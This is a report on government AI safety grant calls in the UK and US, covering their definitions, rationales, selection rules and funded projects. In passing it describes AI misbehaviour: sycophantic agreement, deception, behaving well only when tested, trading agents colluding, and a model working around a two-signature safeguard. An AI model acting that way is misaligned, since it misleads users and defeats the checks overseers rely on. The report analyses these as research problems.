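# Social-science and sociotechnical research in government AI safety grant calls

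## What are these grant calls, and what do they mean by safety and alignment?

A grant call is a funder's published invitation to apply for research money. It sets out the subject, who may apply and how the funder will choose among applications. Since 2023, governments have used grant calls to fund research on AI safety, and several of these calls have been open to economists, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers as well as machine-learning researchers.

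Four programmes, three British and one American, show the range of these calls. Two belong to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which is part of the British government's science and technology department and tests advanced AI models. AISI opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024 and the Alignment Project in July 2025. The third British programme, Responsible AI UK, gets its money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which manages most British public research funding. The American programme is Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in January 2024. The titles use the terms safety, alignment and responsible, which are not interchangeable.

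### Four terms

Alignment is research on making AI systems try to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking them. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes it as covering AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two research goals. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The second goal is alignment in the strict sense. The first, which can involve monitoring a system or limiting what it can access, is usually called AI control, but AISI funds both as alignment.

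The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, uses the word more loosely. It describes alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended", which would include almost any fault in any program. Under the strict definition, a model is misaligned if it has the right answer and gives another, but not if it gets the answer wrong because it doesn't know enough yet.

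Systemic AI safety is the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) name for work on the social systems and infrastructure in which AI operates, as opposed to work on the models. Its call document, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), illustrates the distinction with AI-generated misinformation. AISI ruled out research on fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) so that its statements are more often true, but wanted research on how people can keep their trust in genuine digital content while much AI output remains unreliable. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* makes the same distinction for computer security, separating tests of whether a model can help with a cyber-attack from studies of how vulnerable the power grid or the hospital network is to such an attack. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because AISI also invited work on how AI agents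 (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) behave towards one another, which is hard to study without studying the agents.

Responsible AI is the funders' umbrella term for AI that is lawful, fair, accountable and acceptable to those it affects, with safety as one concern among many. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, the 2023 call for that programme's core research grants, puts AI safety in a theme on harms and benefits, along with privacy, bias, labour rights and sustainability. NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024) applies "responsible" to other technologies as well as AI, including biotechnology and disaster prevention, and lists safety seventh among eleven values.

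Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. It is a way of working rather than a goal, so it can serve any of the other three. AISI said that systemic AI safety draws on both sociotechnical research and safety science, an older engineering discipline that aims to make whole systems and infrastructure safer.

### One chatbot, several problems

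Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot whether a drug dose is right, and the dose is too high. The model may hold the correct figure and still agree with her, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreeable ones. Researchers call this sycophancy. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists it, along with deception, as an alignment problem that applicants could take on. The problem is whether the model itself tries to give true answers, and the likely remedies are changes to its training or tests that expose the habit.

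Now suppose the model is honest and nearly always right, so nurses stop looking doses up and new staff never learn where to look. Then the supplier's service goes down, or an update introduces the same error into every hospital that rents the model. Systemic AI safety deals with this kind of problem, and AISI used medical chatbots as its worked example of a problem statement. It said public bodies lacked figures on how much people use AI models for medical information, standard measures of how much reliance is appropriate, and scenarios for how heavy use would affect the sector. AISI noted that earlier research had concentrated on how well models score on medical question sets. Higher scores would not fill any of those gaps, which require research into what happens on the wards.

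Who decided to use the chatbot and who is accountable for it are responsible-AI questions. The hospital may not have consulted nurses and patients before buying it, and a patient may have no way to learn that a chatbot played a part in her treatment. If she receives an overdose, the nurse, the hospital or the supplier could be liable. UKRI raised these questions more generally in its keystone call, observing that people have few established routes to transparency and redress where public services automate their decisions.

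A sociotechnical researcher could work on any part of this, and would watch the night shift and read the supplier's contract as well as test the software.

The problems have separate names because solving one does not solve the other. An honest model can still leave a ward helpless in an outage, and a ward with clear liability and a paper backup can still receive bad advice from a model that behaves well only when tested. The problems also affect each other, since a nurse who checks doses by habit will catch some of a badly trained model's errors. People disagree about how far this connection justifies paying for work on all of these problems out of a safety budget.

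### How a call selects disciplines

Some funders name the fields they want. UKRI listed thirteen for its keystone projects, including applied ethics, sociology, computer science and engineering. Economics is missing, although one of the themes concerned AI-powered organisations and economies, but UKRI said the list was not exhaustive. NSF gave nine examples, including economics and law. But a list of fields by itself is little guide to which researchers a call favours. In the official listing for its *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute welcomed researchers "in every field and at every career stage", but the rest of the call still favoured some of them over others.

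The scope statement largely determines which fields the call suits. AISI put fine-tuning for accuracy out of scope, which excluded a large part of what machine-learning laboratories do without naming the field. Its suggested topics opened the call to other disciplines. One, on designing markets for AI risks, included the question of how insurers could better price both continuing harms to particular communities and rare catastrophes, which suits economists and actuaries. Another pointed to climate science, epidemiology and financial risk management as sources of methods for simulation and stress-testing. AISI also set a horizon of two to five years and said that it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer, which left little room for philosophical work on distant superintelligence.

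AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that it welcomed non-technical proposals, including ones in international relations, governance and policy, as long as they fitted the programme's priorities and passed the selection criteria. This invitation is much narrower than it first appears, because a lawyer, for example, could apply only with a project on stopping or preventing dangerous behaviour by AI systems.

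Eligibility rules determine which institutions can lead a project, and therefore which kinds of knowledge its leaders bring. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) let universities, civil society organisations and businesses host projects, according to its answers to applicants' questions, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). NSF accepted companies, community organisations and state, local and tribal governments. UKRI limited its keystone grants to universities and recognised research bodies, including parts of the National Health Service with research capacity, and wanted project leads employed at lecturer level or above. So a patients' charity could lead a bid to AISI or NSF, but could join a keystone project only as a partner. The Alignment Project is open to applicants from any country, and some of its funders accept for-profit companies.

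Short of a quota, rules on team composition are the most direct way to mix disciplines. UKRI said it would not fund a keystone application that lacked a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines "engaged in joint activities". If reviewers read that condition strictly, a computer science department could not meet it just by adding an ethicist's name to the form. NSF was less strict. It made the team's composition and expertise a factor in the review, so a narrow team lost marks but stayed in the competition. AISI said that for its systemic grants it particularly valued projects that brought academics together with industry and civil society. That is a mix of workplaces rather than disciplines, so a team of engineers from all three would satisfy it.

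UKRI recruited reviewers for the systemic grants through an open survey addressed to researchers, industry and the charitable sector, and expected about three hours' work from each (UKRI, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, 2024). AISI kept the final decision for itself. It also reserved the right to randomise part of the shortlisting, which would give reviewers less opportunity to favour the methods they know. In the Alignment Project, AISI's own researchers judge the short first-stage applications, and a separate panel assesses the full ones. The advisers listed by the AI Security Institute for the programme are mostly computer scientists. They include one professor of psychology and neural science, but no economists or lawyers.

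Selection criteria that look neutral often favour some disciplines over others. AISI assesses Alignment Project bids on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, and a bid must pass all five. Actionability probably separates disciplines the most. An engineer who proposes a monitoring tool meets it easily, while a historian who proposes to explain why hospitals have trusted bad instruments has to show what somebody would do with the answer. UKRI instead ranked its criteria, putting the quality of the research and its fit with the programme's vision first and treating the balance of skills in the team as secondary. Once a consortium had met the rule on mixed disciplines, better balance could therefore improve its assessment only a little.

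The size and length of awards matter more than applicants from computing may notice. AISI offered up to £200,000 over twelve months for a systemic grant. Within that year, a team studying a hospital ward must hire a researcher, obtain ethical approval and get the hospital's permission, while a team running experiments on language models can start in the first week. Alignment Project awards run from £50,000 to £1 million, with a recommended length of six to 24 months, or four to six months where AISI provides the funding. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants objected that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left them no time to recruit. UKRI's keystone projects got £2 million to £3.5 million each for up to 47 months, and had to reserve a fifth of the money and researchers' time for joint work with other parts of the programme. NSF offered up to $300,000 over two years to teams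 that were still forming, and $750,000 to $1.5 million over three years to those with something to build on. Long awards and planning grants suit disciplines that have to learn each other's vocabulary before they can work together.

### The four programmes

The sums below come from the funders and their partners, and they cover slightly different things. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* described the systemic grants as the first phase of a larger fund, and the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* named the winners. The total for Responsible AI UK, from King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*, covers the programme's own research as well as grants. UKRI set aside up to £10 million of it for keystone projects and took expressions of interest until 15 December 2023. NSF announced more money and more awards than it had planned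 in its call, and philanthropic foundations contributed. The UK government's figure for the Alignment Project includes company contributions, £5.6 million of which came from OpenAI.

| Programme | Funder | Opened | Money | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, with UKRI running the competition | 15 October 2024 | £4m first phase of an £8.5m fund | 20 |
| Responsible AI UK | UKRI | By December 2023 (keystone call) | £31m over five years | 3 to 5 keystone grants planned |
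| ReDDDoT | NSF and philanthropic foundations | 9 January 2024 | Over $18m | 44 |
| Alignment Project | AISI and a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders | 30 July 2025 | Over £27m | 60 |

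## Why did public funders look beyond machine learning?

AISI began by testing models, but by spring 2024 British officials had concluded that this left out much of the risk. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK government guidance that first described the systemic programme, they acknowledged that AISI had so far focused on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm. They argued that the danger to people also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model.

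Researchers had already made three arguments for looking beyond machine learning, and ministers added a fourth. These arguments don't all support broadening research in the same way. Congress had also given the US National Science Foundation (NSF) a mandate in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and US funders had paid for ethical and legal research alongside the Human Genome Project decades earlier.

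### Harm depends on use as well as on the model

AISI took its account of sociotechnical research from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023). All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument came from inside the AI industry. The paper sorts safety tests into three layers by what the tester examines.

The capability layer covers the model and its parts, including its outputs, training data and any output filters. The human interaction layer covers people using the system. The systemic impact layer covers the wider setting the system is part of, such as a national economy or a single clinic.

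Misinformation is their main example. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements, but researchers have to study readers to learn whether those statements deceive anyone. That depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the application labels synthetic content. One experiment they cite found that people more readily believe fabricated stories on video than in text, so two systems with the same error rate could mislead very different numbers of people. Any damage to public trust in the news then depends on how people share information and whether they can turn to fact-checkers or other authorities. Some harms appear only at this third layer, because the effect on each user is too small to detect.

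Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and Weidinger and colleagues rank none above the others. Findings at one layer often point to problems at another. For example, if a system works worse for one group of users, that group may also do worse when a whole sector adopts the system.

A machine-learning team can run capability tests alone, but evaluations at the second layer require people who can design psychological experiments or observe staff in a hospital, sometimes over months, and those at the third require economists and others who study institutions. To find out how much of this work existed, Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of a generative system that they and their reviewers knew of, up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three-quarters dealt only with text. They found four evaluations of audio and none of video. Even among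 the 83 evaluations of misrepresentation of social groups, hardly any looked at disability, age, religion or class.

A shortage of studies may point a funder to neglected work, but it can also mean that the studies are hard to do. Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic effects are difficult to assess because societies and economies are complicated and noisy, and that researchers may not know a system's direct effects until after its release. Before then, researchers have to rely on forecasts or comparisons with earlier technologies. A team with a one-year grant to study a sector that has barely started using AI may produce little more than a forecast.

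The framework also supports AISI's scope rule less than the citation suggests. Weidinger and colleagues want results from all three layers combined, and they say that developers often still control how the layers interact. So a study of nurses who rely too much on a chatbot could well end with a recommendation to change the chatbot. AISI kept model testing for itself and excluded changes to models from the grants, which makes sense as a division of labour but doesn't follow from the framework.

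### Accidents as failures of whole systems

AISI's other named source was *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. It applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. Her first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to a disaster. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flaws in the requirements (what people had asked the software to do) rather than to errors in the code.

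Dobbe's clearest case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified her conduct as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and the lack of any measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Replacing the driver would not have fixed those problems.

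The method that Dobbe takes from Leveson starts with hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. The designers then look for constraints that keep the system out of that state, and these can be physical, organisational, legal or cultural. They also examine whoever controls the process, human or machine, against four conditions:

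- The controller's goal includes the safety constraints.
- It has the power to affect what happens.
- It gets feedback on the state of the process.
- It has an accurate model of how the process works.

Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards, and nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family. Some families had to sell their homes. More accurate statistics would have reduced false accusations, but wrongly accused families would still have needed a proper way to contest the verdict, which is a matter for lawyers and administrators.

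This is a stronger argument for mixing disciplines than the argument from layers, because the other disciplines are part of the safety analysis from the start. A later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), quotes Leveson's list of what system safety includes, including management attitudes, cognitive psychology, the licensing of critical staff and the effect of the legal system on accident investigations.

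He wrote that brief in response to the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts. He objected that the report concentrated on technical remedies and left system safety, which it did discuss, out of its executive summary. He went much further than AISI has, arguing that nobody can build safety into a model alone and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A funder who accepted all of that would struggle to justify paying for alignment research. AISI opened the Alignment Project less than six months later, so it evidently accepted a weaker version of his argument.

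Dobbe warns in the 2022 chapter that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily. Hazard analysis needs a system with a boundary, which is hard to draw around AI because it is so flexible. Staff might use the same chatbot in one week to check doses, draft letters to patients and plan rotas. Another difficulty, which matters more for alignment, is that none of his cases involves software that works around the constraints people put on it. Requiring two people to sign for a high dose is a good defence against a model that makes mistakes, but a weaker one against a model that has learned how to get the second signature, which is the kind of behaviour that alignment researchers worry about.

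### Whose idea of safety?

In "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, challenged the assumption that people agree on what an accident is, which evaluators and safety engineers can mostly make. According to the summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the dominant technical agenda could not settle who should hold AI companies to account or how societies should govern AI. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their central argument that making AI safe has to include protecting rights and democracy, because years of research show that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense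 of those values. On this view, engineers can't define the goal by themselves, because a range of people have a stake in it.

At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar said that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally thorough understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

At the workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell also made the case mathematically, starting from a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose what someone really wants depends on several independent features of the world, say s₁, s₂ and s₃, but she can give a machine a target containing only s₁ and s₂. Under mild assumptions, if the machine keeps optimising, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by her real standard, because the machine gains on s₁ and s₂ by taking from s₃. Alignment researchers use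 this result as a reason to fear badly specified goals. Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics but reinterpreted each feature as belonging to a different person. Anyone whose feature is left out of the target then ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the gains.

A hospital supplier might tune its chatbot for speed, which doctors want, and low cost, which managers want. Patients want explanations, but nobody scores those. Because explanations take time, the tuning would gradually remove them. Audience members pointed to the assumption that the features are independent. If good explanations also reduced repeat questions, tuning for speed would preserve some of them, and the result would follow less directly.

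At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented an experiment on how much a model changes when the public writes its rules. His team asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two sets of rules differed significantly. The models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. This is one experiment with one measure of bias, but it suggests that public involvement can change a model's rules more than its behaviour.

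Lazar and Nelson's argument doesn't fully justify funding social science through grant calls. If safety depends on whose values count, a sociologist has no better claim than an engineer to speak for patients. Their reasoning leads most directly to public participation in decisions about AI. Universities can study participation, but funding that research doesn't give anyone a say in those decisions.

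The best-known reply from the technical side is that different risks need different names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that people think better about problems as different as extinction and unfair bank loans when they keep them apart. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, wanted people to name the specific thing that worries them, such as deepfakes. Others feared that a broad definition would cause political trouble. One person who attended a March 2024 discussion held by the US National AI Advisory Committee told Albergotti that such a definition mixes disputes about content moderation with the prevention of bioweapons, which nobody opposes. The committee nevertheless favored a broad definition and advised the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as an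 "expansive field".

Nelson answered that the broad meaning had come first, among academic researchers and the safety teams of technology companies, and that the British institute had narrowed it in autumn 2023 to technical questions about future systems. She may be right about the history, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that using a single name for both problems helps to solve neither. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a better answer, proposing that every effort to prevent harm from AI be judged on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them. A funder with a fixed budget would still have to decide which merits count for most.

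Yudkowsky objects to the range of problems that share a label, not to involving other disciplines, so his objection doesn't apply to an economist who works on preventing extinction. Some technical researchers have asked for help from other disciplines, including Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who argued in 2019 that alignment needs social scientists. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to a largely technical audience, the speaker argued that better engineering would not be enough because safety is expensive, particularly if a person has to stay involved in every decision, and because it is a common good, so no company has sufficient reason to pay for it. He said that alignment research solves neither problem.

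### Trust, adoption and growth

Ministers had a more practical motive. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the systemic grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, she said that tests for AI models were now in place and that the next phase had to be about "making AI safe across the whole of society", which would need "a broad and diverse pool of talent and disciplines". The government listed protection from deepfakes and cyber-attacks first, then higher productivity. The Canadian innovation minister was the only person quoted in the release who talked about building trust.

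By the time the competition opened in October, Labour had won a general election and the order of priorities had changed. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said his focus was on speeding up AI adoption to raise growth and improve public services, and that public trust was central to this. The UK government reasoned that research would deal with the risks and so give the public confidence, which would lead organisations to adopt AI faster and the economy to grow.

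Neither Kyle nor his department offered evidence for the second link, from research to public confidence. Twenty small research projects are unlikely to change national opinion, and most people will never hear of them. Trust is also a poor measure of safety. If nurses already rely too heavily on a chatbot, a campaign that made them trust it more would lead to more overdoses. A minister who wants adoption also has less use for some findings a good safety programme could produce. Dobbe thinks one of the main benefits of system safety methods would be to show when an organisation shouldn't use AI at all.

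Unlike the researchers' arguments, Kyle's reasoning explains why a finance ministry would pay. It also suited the government's approach to regulation. In the same announcement, the government promised legislation only for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and ruled out blanket rules on the use of AI. A government that leaves most uses unregulated has good reason to want research on where specific safeguards are needed. UKRI's chief executive had already said in May that the grants would underpin "pro-innovation regulation".

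### Which reasons shaped the decisions?

AISI published its call documents soon after these announcements, so comparing the two gives some idea of which arguments officials turned into instructions for applicants.

The arguments from use and from system safety had the clearest influence. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI credited Weidinger and colleagues and Dobbe, and much of its list of topics reads like an application of their work. AISI asked for studies of over-reliance, contingency plans for when AI systems fail, and incident reporting, one of the feedback mechanisms Dobbe recommends. It also criticised the reliance on medical question sets, a problem close to the gap that Weidinger and colleagues found in their survey.

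Trust and adoption had much less visible influence on the grant call. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) repeated the government's passage about public confidence almost word for word in its launch post, but none of the three goals it listed for the first phase mentions confidence or uptake. They were to understand the risks of using advanced AI in key sectors, build a research community and identify promising remedies. AISI's questions to applicants about trust concerned trust in genuine news and in democratic processes. The closest it came to Kyle's concern was a line about under-reliance on AI, in a topic that was mostly about over-reliance. If AISI had designed the call around adoption, it would probably have asked why people distrust AI, or scored bids on their likely effect on uptake.

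Lazar and Nelson's argument reached AISI's call mostly indirectly. AISI's reading list included Curtis and colleagues (2024), whose *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on the *Science* article and looks for common ground between camps that had been in conflict. A few of AISI's questions reflect similar concerns, such as how existing power dynamics shape people's reliance on AI. But AISI did not ask applicants to let affected people decide what counts as a risk. UKRI's keystone call, which included labour rights and redress as themes, was closer to what Lazar and Nelson wanted.

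The most likely explanation is that evaluation research and safety engineering determined what the systemic grants covered, while the promise of trust and growth helped ministers from two parties defend the spending. This is an inference from published texts and should be treated with caution, because the researchers who draft a call cite the papers they know, whatever persuaded the Treasury, and a minister's real reason may never appear in a call document. The launch statements and the calls do not explain why the money went to this programme instead of, for example, more testing of models. An internal business case, an audit or an official's testimony to a parliamentary committee would be much better evidence, since its author would have had to defend the choice against the alternatives.

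## What did the UK's systemic safety grants fund?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded twenty projects, on subjects including judges' use of AI, disinformation during security incidents, and telecoms networks. AISI wanted research on the settings in which people use AI and told applicants not to work on the models themselves, but nearly half of the awards went to projects that work mainly on AI models or agents.

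### What the call let in

The call separated projects by where they would intervene. Suppose someone uses an AI model to make a fake video of a riot and posts it on the night of a real attack. One research team might retrain the model to refuse such requests. Another might work out how platforms could slow the spread of unverified clips, or give broadcasters a way to mark genuine footage so that viewers can check it. In AISI's misinformation example, described earlier, retraining was out of scope and work on trust in genuine content was in scope. The UK government's first announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, had already put work on platforms in scope.

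A practical argument for this rule is that retraining one company's model doesn't change other companies' models, including those that people can download and alter. A reliable mark on genuine footage helps viewers tell it from fakes, whichever model made them.

AISI suggested five cross-sector topics and ten sector-specific ones. The sector topics in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* included AI assistants for police call handlers, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and farmers' dependence on AI tools that might centralise control of the food supply. Under finance, AISI raised the possibility that trading agents could collude without any human intending it.

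Insurance was the clearest opportunity for economists. AISI reasoned that insurers could encourage resilience if they understood AI risks well enough to price them. For example, a hospital with a paper backup for its chatbot would then pay a lower premium than one without, which would give it a financial reason to keep the backup. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few from advanced AI.

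Work on infrastructure for AI agents was more relevant to computer scientists. AISI suggested identifiers for agents (similar to number plates), logs of what agents do, and real-time monitoring. It also asked how a model's situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and ability to modify itself affect how agents treat one another. Because of questions like these, there was never a firm line between systems and models.

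AISI's horizon of two to five years, counted from autumn 2024, covered roughly 2026 to 2029. AISI gave applicants five assumptions about that period: more sectors would take up AI, models would act on users' behalf, audio and video would improve, models would adapt to individual users' tastes and beliefs, and models would increasingly interact with one another. AISI chose the short horizon based on what a small grant could usefully study. Shahar Avin, who led the programme with AISI's research director Christopher Summerfield, was familiar with more distant risks, as he was on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre.

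### From 300 applications to 20 awards

More than 300 applicants submitted by the 26 November 2024 deadline. Reviewers had from 28 November to 5 December to read and score the applications. UKRI had recruited the reviewers through its open survey. It closed the survey on 25 November, before it could know the full mix of subjects the applications covered.

According to the AI Security Institute, more than 150 external reviewers shortlisted 82 applications. If each reviewer spent the three hours UKRI expected, 150 reviewers would have had a combined total of about an hour and a half for each application they assessed. With three readers per application, that leaves half an hour per reading. This is enough to reject a weak proposal, but not much time for an engineer to judge the quality of an ethnographic study of a council office.

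A panel of experts then assessed the shortlist on merit and potential impact. Siân John, a member of EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI didn't name the other members, so its announcement doesn't show how many came from the social sciences. AISI made the final selection. It had told applicants that it would weigh the panel's recommendations together with the programme's objectives, which left it free to balance the portfolio. It had also allowed for a partial lottery, but its account of the selection doesn't mention one.

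Fewer than one applicant in fifteen won a grant. AISI gave no breakdown of the applications by discipline, so it is impossible to tell whether sociologists, for example, did better than computer scientists. Universities lead seventeen of the twenty projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science; Newton's Tree, a health technology company; and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. No trade union or patients' group appears among the named organisations, although civil society bodies could apply.

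### What the twenty projects work on

The table classifies a project as model-focused if it aims to change how people build, run or test an AI model or agent, systems-focused if it studies the people and organisations around the AI, and "both" if it does both. AISI published no such classification. The sorting and count are original to this report and based on project titles and AISI's one-line descriptions of its themes, which are thin evidence for some projects. A question mark means a project could reasonably go in another group.

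| Group | Project leads | Organisations | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Bibi, Torr, Mahdi | Oxford | Testing and certifying agents that work through a computer's operating system |
| Model (?) | Serb, Prodromakis | Edinburgh | An AI guide for investment strategies |
| Model | Miceli-Barone, Belle, Cohen | Edinburgh | Agents' behaviour in competitive and cooperative games |
| Model | Kogias, Haddadi | Imperial College London | Running AI models without exposing private data |
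| Model | Bronstein, Rabbany, Huang | Oxford, McGill, Mila | Agents that assess whether information is true |
| Model | Hawes, Chang | Oxford | Hard choices in AI decision-making |
| Model | Lu, Palade, Davis | Coventry | AI-generated training data for self-driving vehicles |
| Model (?) | Zaidi, Nizami, Hafeez | Leeds | Cooperation among agents in telecoms |
| Model | Du | King's College London | Cooperation in groups of AI agents |
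| Systems | Babuta, Janjeva, Stockwell | Alan Turing Institute | Disinformation and public disorder during security incidents |
| Systems | Sheil, Schooling, Ganesh | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Safe use of AI in the public sector |
| Systems | Bentley, Meadow, Wavell | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Workers' skills alongside AI-controlled machines |
| Systems | Macrae | Nottingham | Investigating and learning from AI incidents |
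| Systems | Neff | Queen Mary | Workplace capabilities for dealing with AI risks |
| Systems (?) | Keers, Liu, McCarroll | Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions |
| Systems | Thomson, Waine | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard industries |
| Both (?) | Liza, Ahmed, Deane | East Anglia, Sussex | Resilience and accountability in the use of AI |
| Both | Shuaib | Newton's Tree | Introducing and overseeing language models in clinics |
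| Both | McGill, Jones, Guha | Glasgow, Edinburgh | Privacy and AI in wearable devices |
| Both | Ehsan, Stilgoe, Milford | Southampton, UCL, Queensland University of Technology | AI that works out where a photograph was taken |

This gives nine model-focused awards, seven systems-focused and four that do both. Depending on how the four doubtful cases are classified, the model-focused count could be anywhere from seven to eleven. So at least a third of the awards went mainly to work on models and agents, although the programme was designed to look beyond models.

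Most of that work fits the call. Five of the nine projects concern agents, which AISI had invited people to study. Even the Coventry project on training data is plausibly systemic, since vehicles from different manufacturers could have the same flaws if they are trained on similar artificial data. Hawes and Chang's project is harder to fit, because AISI described it as a fundamental improvement to how AI systems decide.

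Insurance and markets for risk, which AISI had suggested as subjects, don't appear in any of the twenty titles. The projects nearest to economics are probably the ones on cooperation among agents, which use games that economists also study. AISI didn't publish the rejected proposals, so it's unclear whether it received no good bids on insurance or received several that lost to stronger ones.

### Four of the projects

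Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, are working on "hard choices". Chang is known for arguing that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity. Suppose a patient can have an operation that would probably give her more years of life, or tablets that would give her fewer but easier ones. She has all the facts, and neither option seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the operation, such as a hospital stay one day shorter, should make it the better choice. Often it doesn't, and Chang concludes that the options were not equal.

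This causes a problem for any AI system that ranks options by a single score. The operation's score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the tablets' score, so the system cannot represent parity. It will recommend whichever option scores slightly higher, as if the choice were easy. AI companies commonly train language models using scores of this kind, which they derive from people's ratings.

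One remedy is to replace the single score with a set of scores. The system would prefer an option only when every score favours it, and would otherwise leave the decision to the patient. Philosophers dispute what disagreement among the scores represents. It may fit better with the view that some options can't be compared at all, which Chang rejects. The philosopher John Broome has argued that in many such cases "better than" is vague. An engineer could accept any of these views and still build a system that asks the patient. The more serious practical problem is telling a hard choice from missing information. A system that lacks a patient's test results should look for them rather than ask her what she values, and a nurse who is sent every decision will soon approve them without reading.

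AISI described the project's purpose as "safer and more aligned choices". That makes it alignment research by the definitions set out earlier, although AISI funded it through the systemic programme. Unlike most projects on the list, it needs a philosopher, because the engineering depends on an account of value that philosophers still dispute.

Carl Macrae, at the University of Nottingham, has a project on how people investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The project's title refers to a "learning infrastructure", which suggests more than a database. In aviation, crews report near misses, independent investigators work out the causes, and their recommendations reach every airline. AISI's call had asked for this kind of link between the people who notice a risk and those who could act on it.

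Many AI failures would go unnoticed without a way to pool incident reports. If an update made a hospital chatbot slightly wrong about one drug, a nurse in each of forty hospitals might correct a single bad answer and go back to work, and nobody would see a pattern until someone put the forty reports together. Investigators would also need the supplier to keep a copy of the faulty version, which it might replace within weeks. The number of reports would be a poor measure of safety, because hospitals where staff feel able to admit mistakes send in more of them. These problems are as much organisational and legal as technical, and they would remain even if the models became much more reliable.

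Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London is called Work for AI Safety. One of AISI's themes included training union workers to recognise AI risks, which almost certainly refers to Neff's project, since the others in that theme concern operators' skills and local government. The argument for this approach is that workers see failures early. A warehouse picker or call handler knows that a system has started giving strange instructions long before the supplier does, and a union gives her a way to raise the problem without complaining alone.

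Training may not be enough, because Dobbe's four conditions for safe control, described earlier, include having the power to change what happens. A course can give a worker a better model of the process by teaching her how the AI system fails, but it can't give her the authority to switch the system off. If her employer measures how fast she follows the system's instructions, she may see an error and follow them anyway. A good way to test the training would be to plant errors in a system and compare how often trained and untrained staff catch them and how often they then act. A union might do more by negotiating a right to stop work than by running courses.

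Yali Du, at King's College London, is evaluating how groups of generative agents cooperate. A standard way to study cooperation is the public goods game. In one version, four players each get £10 and can pay any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. If everyone pays in everything, each player ends up with £20, and if nobody pays, each keeps £10. But a player gets back only 50p for each pound they put in, so one who pays nothing while the other three pay in full ends up with £25. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

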